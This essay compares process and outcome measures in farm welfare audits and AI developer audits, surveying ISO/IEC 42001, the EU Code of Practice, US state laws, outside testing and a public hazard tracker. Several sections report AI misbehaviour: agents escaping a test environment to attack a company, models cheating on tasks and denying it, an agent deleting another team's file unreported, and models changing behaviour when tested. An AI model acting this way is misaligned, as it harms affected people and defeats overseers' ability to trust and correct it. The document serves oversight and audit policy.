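# Outcome-based and process-based measures in AI safety audits: evidence from livestock welfare auditing

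## Two kinds of measure in farm audits and AI audits

An audit is a structured check of an organisation against stated claims or standards. Auditors examine company accounts, factories, farms and, more recently, the companies that build artificial intelligence. In each setting, they can use two kinds of measure. Process measures cover what the organisation has and does, such as its policies, staff, equipment and procedures. Outcome measures cover the results these are meant to improve, such as how many cows are lame or how often an AI model helps someone who wants to break into a computer network.

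Animal welfare scientists have compared the two kinds of measure on working farms for more than twenty years. Audits of AI developers are much newer, and no study seems to have tested whether the farm findings apply to them. The case for learning from farms is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of audit are.

### What an audit is

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. These criteria may come from a law, a published standard, a contract or the audited organisation's own plans.

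ISO also sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or pays someone to do so on its behalf, as when a dairy farmer walks round the herd with a checklist. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a supermarket sends its own staff to look at its milk suppliers. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification company or a government agency, examines the organisation.

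Who conducts an audit is separate from what the audit measures. A third-party auditor can check only written policies, while a farmer can measure outcomes by counting lame cows. Independence gives outsiders a reason to believe the findings, but an independent review of documents still doesn't measure results.

### How a farm assurance scheme works

A farm assurance scheme is a private programme that certifies farms against a standard and inspects them periodically. *Purpose, scope and value of farm assurance* (2026), a joint paper by the British farmers' union (NFU) and the industry's levy board (AHDB), states that schemes exist to reassure customers that food meets agreed standards and to spare buyers from running their own audit systems. In Britain, three kinds of body share the work, according to the *Report on the Welfare Implications of Farm Assurance Schemes* (2005) by the Farm Animal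 Welfare Council, which advised the government. The scheme owner writes the standard. A certification body sends assessors to farms and decides which farms get a certificate. The national accreditation service, UKAS, monitors the certification bodies every year and reassesses them every four years.

Red Tractor, a large British scheme, normally makes routine visits at least every twelve months in most sectors, according to its *About assessments*. RSPCA Assured, the animal charity's scheme, tells farmers that its assessor will look at the animals, check the paperwork and talk to the people who tend the stock. A farmer who falls short has to prove that the fault has been fixed. If compliance is poor, Red Tractor's *Risk-based approach to assessments* provides for an unannounced spot check, and for suspension if that also goes badly. The law does not require farmers to join a scheme, but an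 audit can decide whether a farm has a market. A very large share of the scheme members who answered the Farm Animal Welfare Council's postal survey said they had no option but to join, because their buyers required it.

### AI developers, safety frameworks and model evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The definition excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many companies have published one voluntarily, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026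 warns of expanding capabilities* notes, though few jurisdictions have begun to formalise requirements for managing the risks.

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. An evaluator might give the model two hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, so it helps to say "model evaluation" when referring only to tests of models.

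Writers on AI auditing have made a distinction similar to the one between process and outcome. *Can AI be Auditable? (2025)* contrasts a broad conception of auditing, which examines how a developer governs itself, with a narrow one, which examines how the AI system behaves. A broad audit needs the developer's cooperation because the developer holds the evidence, but outsiders can carry out a narrow audit without the developer's approval if they can use the system.

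### Process and outcome measures on a farm

The farm vocabulary is more exact, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the use of animal-based measures* (2012) sets out most of it. Resource-based measures concern the animals' physical surroundings and what the farmer provides, such as space, housing and bedding. Management-based measures concern what people on the farm do, such as how often they milk the cows or whether they give pain relief when castrating an animal. Both are process measures. Animal-based measures record how an animal responds to these conditions and practices, or how they affect it, for example its gait, its wounds or how fat it is.

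Animal-based measures are direct when the assessor takes them from the animal, and indirect when they come from records of growth, health or culling, or from devices such as water meters. Welfare is a property of each animal, but a certificate covers the whole farm, so the assessor scores individual cows and combines the scores into a figure for the group. For example, the prevalence of lameness is the percentage of cows whose gait is worse than a set level.

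A measure's category depends on what it describes, not on where the auditor finds the evidence. EFSA puts staff training records among the process measures and culling records among the animal-based ones, though both are paper records. Loose faeces on the floor also count as an animal-based measure, because they are evidence of diarrhoea in the group, even if the assessor never sees the sick animal. The same rule works for an AI developer. A description of the security team is evidence about process, while a list of the past year's break-ins is evidence about outcomes.

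### Why welfare scientists turned to the animals

British farm assurance developed around inputs. The Farm Animal Welfare Council thought this natural, since inputs are clear-cut and quick to check. It also observed that assessors could often complete such an audit without looking at the animals. Austrian researchers also relied on inputs. They wanted their Animal Needs Index to be a simple way to certify minimum housing standards on many kinds of farm, so they scored things like stall length and the feeding and drinking facilities.

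Researchers began to object around 2000. *Animal welfare assessment in farm assurance schemes (2001)* found that assessments in British schemes rested almost entirely on resources and management and gave little attention to the animals' welfare. The paper proposed a method for assessing welfare directly, and added that even if the method proved unusable on routine visits, it could still be used to audit the schemes. That is, outcome measures could be used occasionally to check whether the cheaper process measures worked.

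To decide what to look for, one group of researchers then ran a Delphi study, sending two rounds of postal questionnaires to specialists in cattle, pigs and laying hens. *Animal based measures for the assessment of welfare state* reports that this produced 22 aspects of welfare for cattle, 23 for pigs and 28 for hens. The specialists ranked lameness as most important in dairy cattle and pigs, and feather condition as most important in hens. For *Assessment of the welfare of dairy cattle using animal-based measurements*, Whay, Main and colleagues assessed 53 English dairy farms in the winter of 2000/01, using a protocol of direct observations and farm records.

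The vocabulary spread from about the same date. Brscic, Contiero and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the General Animal-Based Measures Codified Terms*, searched three decades of papers and found "animal-based measure" and its synonyms from 2001 onwards, with a peak in 2009. That year Welfare Quality, a large European project, published a farm assessment built mostly on such measures. The search counted only the general terms, which appeared in just 1.5 per cent of the animal welfare papers it covered. Scientists had been scoring lameness long before they had a general name for such measures.

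The scientific argument for the shift is that a resource affects welfare only through an animal, and animals differ. EFSA notes that the same conditions can produce different responses depending on an animal's age or stage of lactation, and that conditions also interact with one another. An assessor of dairy housing, for example, can measure the size of a cow's resting cubicle and the softness of its floor, or time how long the cow takes to lie down. A cubicle that meets every dimension in the standard may still be awkward for a large cow. Brscic and colleagues cite cubicles as a case where researchers came to prefer the animal-based measure.

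Field evidence also points to a gap between what farms provide and how their animals fare. *Towards a 'Good Life' for Farm Animals* describes a pilot in which researchers placed 15 pig farms in five tiers according to what they provided under six headings, including floor space, foraging and physical comfort. Some outcomes varied with the tier, but farms within a single tier differed so much in their outcomes that the researchers judged both kinds of measure necessary for an accurate assessment. The sample is small, and provision may still matter a good deal, but the result counts against assessing provision instead of examining the pigs.

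Animal-based measures also let assessors compare different kinds of farm. A herd on pasture has no cubicles to measure, but an assessor can score its cows' gait and compare the result with that of an indoor herd. *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes* lists such comparisons among the advantages of outcome measures.

The older measures kept some advantages. Inputs are easy to measure and stable over time, according to the same paper, whereas the Farm Animal Welfare Council warned that animal-based assessment is hard to do validly and reliably and depends on the assessor's judgement. Animal-based measures also do not conclusively identify the cause of poor welfare, according to *Modelling Farm Animal Welfare*. An assessor who finds a third of a herd lame still does not know whether to blame the floor, the foot trimming or the breeding. The same paper treats resource-based measures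 as a risk assessment, because they show what might go wrong and what the farmer could change. In 2005 the council recommended that schemes include more welfare outcomes alongside the key inputs, and most protocols of the time mixed the two.

### The chain from policy to harm

Process and outcome are the two ends of a longer sequence. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out a causal chain for AI. The chain runs from institutions and their rules, through decisions about training, security and deployment, to a model's capabilities and then its effects on the world. Apollo Research places five kinds of audit along it: audits of governance, security, deployment and training design, and evaluations of the AI system itself. A shorter chain is enough for a comparison with farms.

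| Link | At an AI developer | On a dairy farm | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The safety framework requires a hacking test before release | The herd health plan requires regular foot trimming | The organisation has committed itself on paper |
| Procedure carried out | Staff ran the test on the right model, before release | Somebody trimmed the cows' feet | The organisation did what it promised |
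| Behaviour under test | The share of hacking tasks that the model completes | The cows' gait on the day of the visit | The state of the model or herd under the conditions of the check |
| Behaviour in use | What the model does for its real users | The cows' gait during the rest of the year | The state of the model or herd when no assessor is there |
| Harm in the world | Break-ins that the model made possible | The pain that the cows suffer | Whether the thing the standard exists to prevent has happened |

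Process measures cover the written policy and the procedure. Outcome measures cover the rest of the table, some much closer to harm than others. At every step down the table, something can go wrong that a check higher up would miss.

A company can have a written policy without carrying it out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known weaknesses in its software unpatched, and attackers exploited them. The paper also notes that governance audits are the cheapest kind, since they rely mainly on interviews, document review and walking through procedures, and that their findings stay true the longest. Farm assessors measured stalls for much the same reasons.

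Staff can also carry out a procedure faithfully and get a poor result, as the spread of outcomes among similar pig farms suggests. A developer may train a model at length to refuse harmful requests, but the model may still fulfill some of them, and an auditor could not discover this by inspecting the training schedule.

The analogy between farm audits and AI audits weakens when behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. One reason is that test tasks differ from real ones. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real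 use and change their behaviour accordingly. Farmers can tidy up before an inspection, but a cow does not know that the visit counts, and her hooves will be in the same condition the next day.

The last step, from behaviour to harm, is shorter on a farm than in AI. Assessors cannot measure a cow's pain directly and must rely on signs of it, but severe lameness is very nearly the harm itself, and they can see it on the farm. Attack code written by an AI model harms no one until somebody uses it, perhaps months later and against people who have never heard of the developer. How much damage a model can do also depends heavily on what Apollo Research calls affordances, the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings give it to influence the world. A model with a dangerous skill can do less damage without internet access than with a browser and a bank account.

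This greater distance makes the case for process measures stronger in AI than on farms. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part, such as a model in isolation, and draws a conclusion about the whole. Risk, they argue, comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, because a thief may steal it or staff may use it carelessly inside the company. An auditor could not judge the company's security from the model's score on a behavioural test, even a perfect one.

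### Hard cases

Some measures do not fit neatly into either category, and model evaluations are the most important of these. If a safety framework requires a hacking test before release, an auditor who confirms that the developer ran the test is checking process. The result, say 3 tasks completed out of 200, is an outcome, but only of the test. It is a valid measure of harm only to the extent that the tasks resemble real attacks, and only if real attackers would get no more out of the model than the evaluators did. A standard that only requires that the developer "conducts evaluations" is therefore a process standard, even though it seems to be about behaviour. The farm equivalent is a standard that requires the farmer to score the herd for lameness every month but does not require the auditor to look at the scores.

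A farmer's record of deaths combines outcome and process in a different way. EFSA's scheme rightly classes it as an indirect animal-based measure, since it concerns what happened to the animals. Unlike direct observation, it also covers the months when no assessor was present. The figures vary enough to be informative. *The relationship between common data-based indicators and the welfare*, a study of 35 Swiss dairy farms, reports yearly cow mortality ranging from zero to 10.7 per cent, with no recorded deaths on at least a quarter of the farms. But the auditor relies on the farmer's bookkeeping, which is a process, and the farmer has a stake in the result.

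An auditor can sometimes check such a record with arithmetic. If a farm began the year with 100 cows, added 30, sold 25 and now has 97, eight more have left the herd (100 + 30 − 25 − 97 = 8). If the book records three deaths, five cows are still unaccounted for. The check works because cows can be counted and somebody else has usually kept a record of the sales. An auditor has no such outside total for checking an AI developer's count of harmful conversations.

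An empty incident log is even harder to interpret, because the number of entries depends both on how many incidents happen and on how likely the staff are to notice and record each one. If that likelihood is *d*, and the staff catch or miss each incident independently of the others, then the chance that *n* real incidents leave the log empty is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With 20 incidents and a detection rate of 2 per cent, the log stays empty about two times in three. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, it stays empty about once in a million. An empty log is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the company looks hard for incidents, and the auditor cannot tell from the log whether it does. The detection rate is a measure of process. To estimate it, the auditor could ask who reads the reports and how many conversations they sample, or plant a few known incidents and check whether they appear in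 the log.

A few process measures predict the outcome so well that an auditor misses little by checking them alone. In EFSA's example, auditors can reliably judge thirst by checking the drinkers, because water provision correlates well with how thirsty the animals are. Cutting an AI model off from every network may be similar, since an auditor who has confirmed the isolation need not test whether the model would misuse an internet connection. Checking the process alone works only when its link to the outcome is strong and well understood, and nobody has yet measured the strength of that link for most AI safety practices.

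An assessor on a farm has a few hours, and an AI auditor has whatever time and access the developer allows, so neither can check every step from the written policy to the final harm. Each has to decide which steps to check and what a good finding at each step proves.

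## What audits of AI developers check today

Most formal audits of AI developers check paperwork. Outside researchers test how models behave, but usually by private arrangement with the developer and seldom as part of an audit required by law or for certification. Once a model is in use, the developer does most of the monitoring and reporting.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In January 2028, Illinois will become the first US jurisdiction to require frontier developers to have an outside auditor examine their safety frameworks.

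### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. It applies to a hospital that buys an AI system as well as to the company that trained the model. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the findings. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

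The audit resembles a farm assurance visit. A certification body first reads the documents, then interviews people and checks records for signs that staff follow the routines. A certificate lasts three years, with lighter yearly checks in between. The auditor can establish that a policy exists and that staff carry it out, which are the first two links in the chain from policy to harm.

The standard does not limit how often a model may misbehave. It requires the organisation to monitor how well its management system works, but the organisation chooses what to monitor and what counts as good enough. A developer whose model complied with one in ten dangerous requests could in principle stay certified, as long as staff had recorded the figure, assessed the risk and followed the company's own procedure for dealing with it.

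Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Developers also publish security credentials such as SOC 2 reports, for which accountants examine a company's controls over its data. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, these credentials support particular technical claims. The paper found little evidence that outside assurance covers how a whole company governs itself or whether it complies with its safety framework.

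### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

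The safety chapter requires evidence closer to outcomes than ISO/IEC 42001 does, including evidence of how models behave under test. A signatory has to write a safety framework, test its models for systemic risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the European Commission. It also has to bring in independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

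The code has looser requirements for who checks the company itself. Its eighth commitment requires a signatory to make somebody responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that the company can choose who does this work. Either an internal audit department or an outside firm would meet the requirement.

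Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. These reports cover actual harm, but the company supplies them, so they depend on how hard it looks for incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

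### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

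*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The verification part is less developed. The paper argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires an annual independent audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

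New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. For example, a limit on test scores written into law in 2025 might refer to a test that every model now passes.

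In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped the offline environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law defines a critical incident narrowly. For instance, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A regulator who relied only on the reports the law requires could have missed one of the year's clearest examples of a model doing harm outside a test.

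Illinois went further on audits with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, which requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

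Auditors in Illinois will check each developer against its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the purpose of the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build weapons that cause mass casualties. The owner of a British farm scheme writes one standard for all its members, but each developer audited in Illinois will write its own, so a company that promises little will find it easy to pass.

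The scope of these laws also determines which harms anyone looks for. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that companies and regulators cover, and found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or AI helping users to harm themselves. California has since addressed part of this gap with SB 1119, signed in September 2026, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Those audits also check compliance with the law, and do not have to establish whether fewer children come to harm.

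### Reviews of whether a developer follows its framework

Until the Illinois audits begin, outsiders review a developer's compliance with its own framework only if the developer invites them, and few developers have. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that outside assessors focused on technical systems, often on the model alone, and paid comparatively little attention to safety culture or to how a company makes decisions about risk.

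In some early cases, outsiders have reviewed a company's safety reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Other outsiders reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. Such reviewers look for weak steps in the company's argument that a model is safe enough. This is more thorough than confirming that a document exists, but the reviewers still work largely from evidence the company has gathered.

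A full compliance review would look for proof that the developer kept each promise in its framework. If the framework requires a biology test before release, the reviewer would check when staff ran the test, on which version of the model, and who saw the result. If it forbids release above a certain score, the reviewer would also check the score. How much the reviewer learns about outcomes therefore depends on whether the developer promised only to run tests or also to keep the results within a stated limit.

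Frequent model releases also make auditing difficult. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would span about three of them. A finding about one model's refusals might be out of date by the next release. The paper rates assurance about models as the quickest to go out of date and the most disruptive to obtain, though this assurance also gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities.

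### Outside testing before release

Tests by outsiders are the main source of independent evidence about how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some models before their developers release them. Brundage and colleagues report that this work has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Private organisations do similar work under contract. For example, Apollo Research tests models for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests how well they can carry out cyberattacks.

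The evaluators usually have less access than a farm assessor, who can enter the barn. Most can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, like an ordinary user. A few have seen the model's written reasoning or internal company documents. Hardly any can examine the model's internal workings. Developers decide whether to take part and can influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the evaluators may publish. Some evaluators also depend on the developer for funding.

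Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to test them again. They also found the public record incomplete. Developers sometimes mention outside evaluators in a system card, the document they publish about a new model, without naming the evaluators or describing their methods. Readers then cannot tell whether a statement such as "external testing found no serious problems" is based on two days of work or two months.

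Outside tests can still produce results that no review of documents would. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026), Constantin reported that the UK institute had tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This finding is about the models' behaviour, so it holds regardless of how good the developers' honesty policies are. It does not show how often the same models cheat on ordinary work.

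### Gray Swan's public tracker

In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a public record of model behaviour that comes closer to addressing that question. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and holds reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes all the results. It keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in later models' training data.

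One benchmark measures how often AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. This cheating, called reward hacking, includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent ought to respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

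Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, running each variant of a scenario five times. It calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, then averages those shares across all 25. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent respectively.

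An average of this kind can hide very different patterns. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent (1 ÷ 25), as would a model that cheated in 4 per cent of the runs of every scenario. A customer could avoid the first model's weakness by not using it for one type of task, but could not do the same with the second. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, which helps readers tell such patterns apart. The uncertainty ranges are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which makes its rank among models with similar scores unclear but is far too narrow to explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 per cent.

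Models rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan also measures how often people can break a model's safeguards. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan draws many of its attacks from public competitions. It has run 19 since September 2024, in which participants tested 147 models over 8.5 million conversations.

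The tracker consists almost entirely of outcome measures. Gray Swan does not ask what policies a developer has, and it does not need the developer's agreement to run the tests. It pays for the public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker is not an audit under ISO's definition, because nobody has set a rate of cheating above which a model fails. It also covers only behaviour in tests. The scenarios imitate office work, so any harm in them, such as a team losing its file, is simulated.

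### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

The law already requires outcome audits for some AI systems, though not for frontier AI. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

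The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

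The measure normally comes from records of real applicants, so, unlike any of the tests of frontier models, it describes how the tool behaves in use. However, auditors may use invented test data when there are too few real records. Several employers may also rely on one audit that pools their data, and the ratio may then not describe any one of them. The ratio also does not show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well.

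Compliance looks poor, but its exact level is unknown. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants. A missing report might mean that the employer broke the law, that it used the considerable discretion the law allows to decide its tool didn't count, or that it used no such tool. The researchers called this situation null compliance.

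Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with bad figures decided the law did not apply to them, and the published audits are not enough to tell which. A second study from 2024, *Auditing Work* by Lara Groves and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from the companies that make the tools, and the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor.

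New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department that enforces Local Law 144 had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law has a precise formula for the outcome it measures, but the formula is of little use when an organisation can decide whether it is audited.

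### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a frontier developer can range from two weeks of sending questions to a model to years of access to the company's offices and computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at every level examine both how the systems behave and how the organisation works, but they take less on trust at higher levels.

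| Level | Time and rough cost | Access the auditor needs | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
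| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas that the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
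| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The difference between the first two levels matters most for the near future. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, confirm that managers followed the rules for approving the release, and check that the model being audited is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and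 count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. The two higher levels are for cases where the stakes are high enough that an auditor has to allow for deliberate deception, up to and including checks on an agreement between the United States and China.

One argument for auditing whole companies is that an audit of only one part can mislead in four ways. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one and miss an internal version with wider permissions. A developer can also change the system around a model after the audit, such as by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when a program splits the work into steps that look harmless. Finally, a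 company may secure its public product but leave its research computers poorly protected. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware evidence matters because a large block of computing time that the company cannot account for may point to a model the auditor does not know about. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a test report is less reliable if the people who wrote it were under pressure to finish by a launch date.

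These are good reasons to look beyond the model, but they come from reasoning and from other industries, not from any comparison of audited and unaudited AI developers. Financial auditors examine whole organisations and still missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that attention to procedure could cause auditors to overlook deeper problems. Widening an audit from the model to the company adds mostly process measures and, if the auditor's time is fixed, may leave less time for testing.

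### How far down the chain each regime reaches

The table uses the five links from written policy to harm. It separates what an outsider checks from what the developer reports about itself, because several regimes cover harm, the last link, only through the developer's own reports.

| Regime | Who checks | Main evidence | Furthest link that an outsider checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
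| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Policies, records, interviews | Procedure carried out | In use; voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Framework, model reports, test results | Behaviour under test; the developer reports harm | In force for signatories; the Commission can fine providers |
| California's SB 53 | State government; no required outside audit | Published framework and reports | Written policy, as a rule; the developer reports some harm | In force |
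| New York's RAISE Act | State government; no required annual outside audit | Published framework and reports | Written policy, as a rule; the developer reports some harm | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's safety act | Independent auditor | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Procedure carried out, or further if the framework promises results | Audits begin in January 2028 |
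| Voluntary framework reviews | Invited outsiders such as METR | The developer's safety reasoning and evidence | Usually procedure; sometimes behaviour under test | A few early examples |
| Testing before release | Government institutes and private evaluators | Results of model evaluations | Behaviour under test | Mostly voluntary; a few developers take part |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Private tests with published results | Behaviour under test | Public since December 2026 |
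| New York City's Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group | Behaviour in use, where the data are real | In force; few published audits |

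## Whether an indicator tracks real safety

An auditor may find that 22 per cent of a herd is lame, or that a model cheats in 4 per cent of test runs. These figures matter only as signs of how well the cows live or how safe the model is, which nobody can observe directly. An indicator's validity is the degree to which it measures what people use it to measure, so it depends on the use. For example, a count of lame cows may be a good guide to pain but a poor guide to hunger.

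### Four kinds of validity

Researchers have names for several ways of checking validity, though usage varies between fields. *On-farm welfare assessment in cattle* (Knierim and Winckler, 2009) applies some of the terms to farms, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language model benchmarks.

| Kind | Question | Farm example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
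| Content validity | Does the measure cover every important part of the target? | A lameness score leaves out hunger, fear and most diseases | A test of refusals leaves out whether the model deceives its users |
| Criterion validity | Does it agree with another measure that matters? | Cows that walk badly should visit the milking robot less often | Models that carry out fewer harmful tasks should also resist attempts to get round their safeguards |
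| Predictive validity | Does it forecast what happens later or elsewhere? | A cow's reaction to a stranger should forecast her reaction to people at milking | An agent's rate of cheating in tests should forecast its rate with customers |
| Construct validity | Does it respond to the target itself and not to something else? | Gait should change when a cow's pain changes | A test of bias should respond to bias and not to skill at reasoning |

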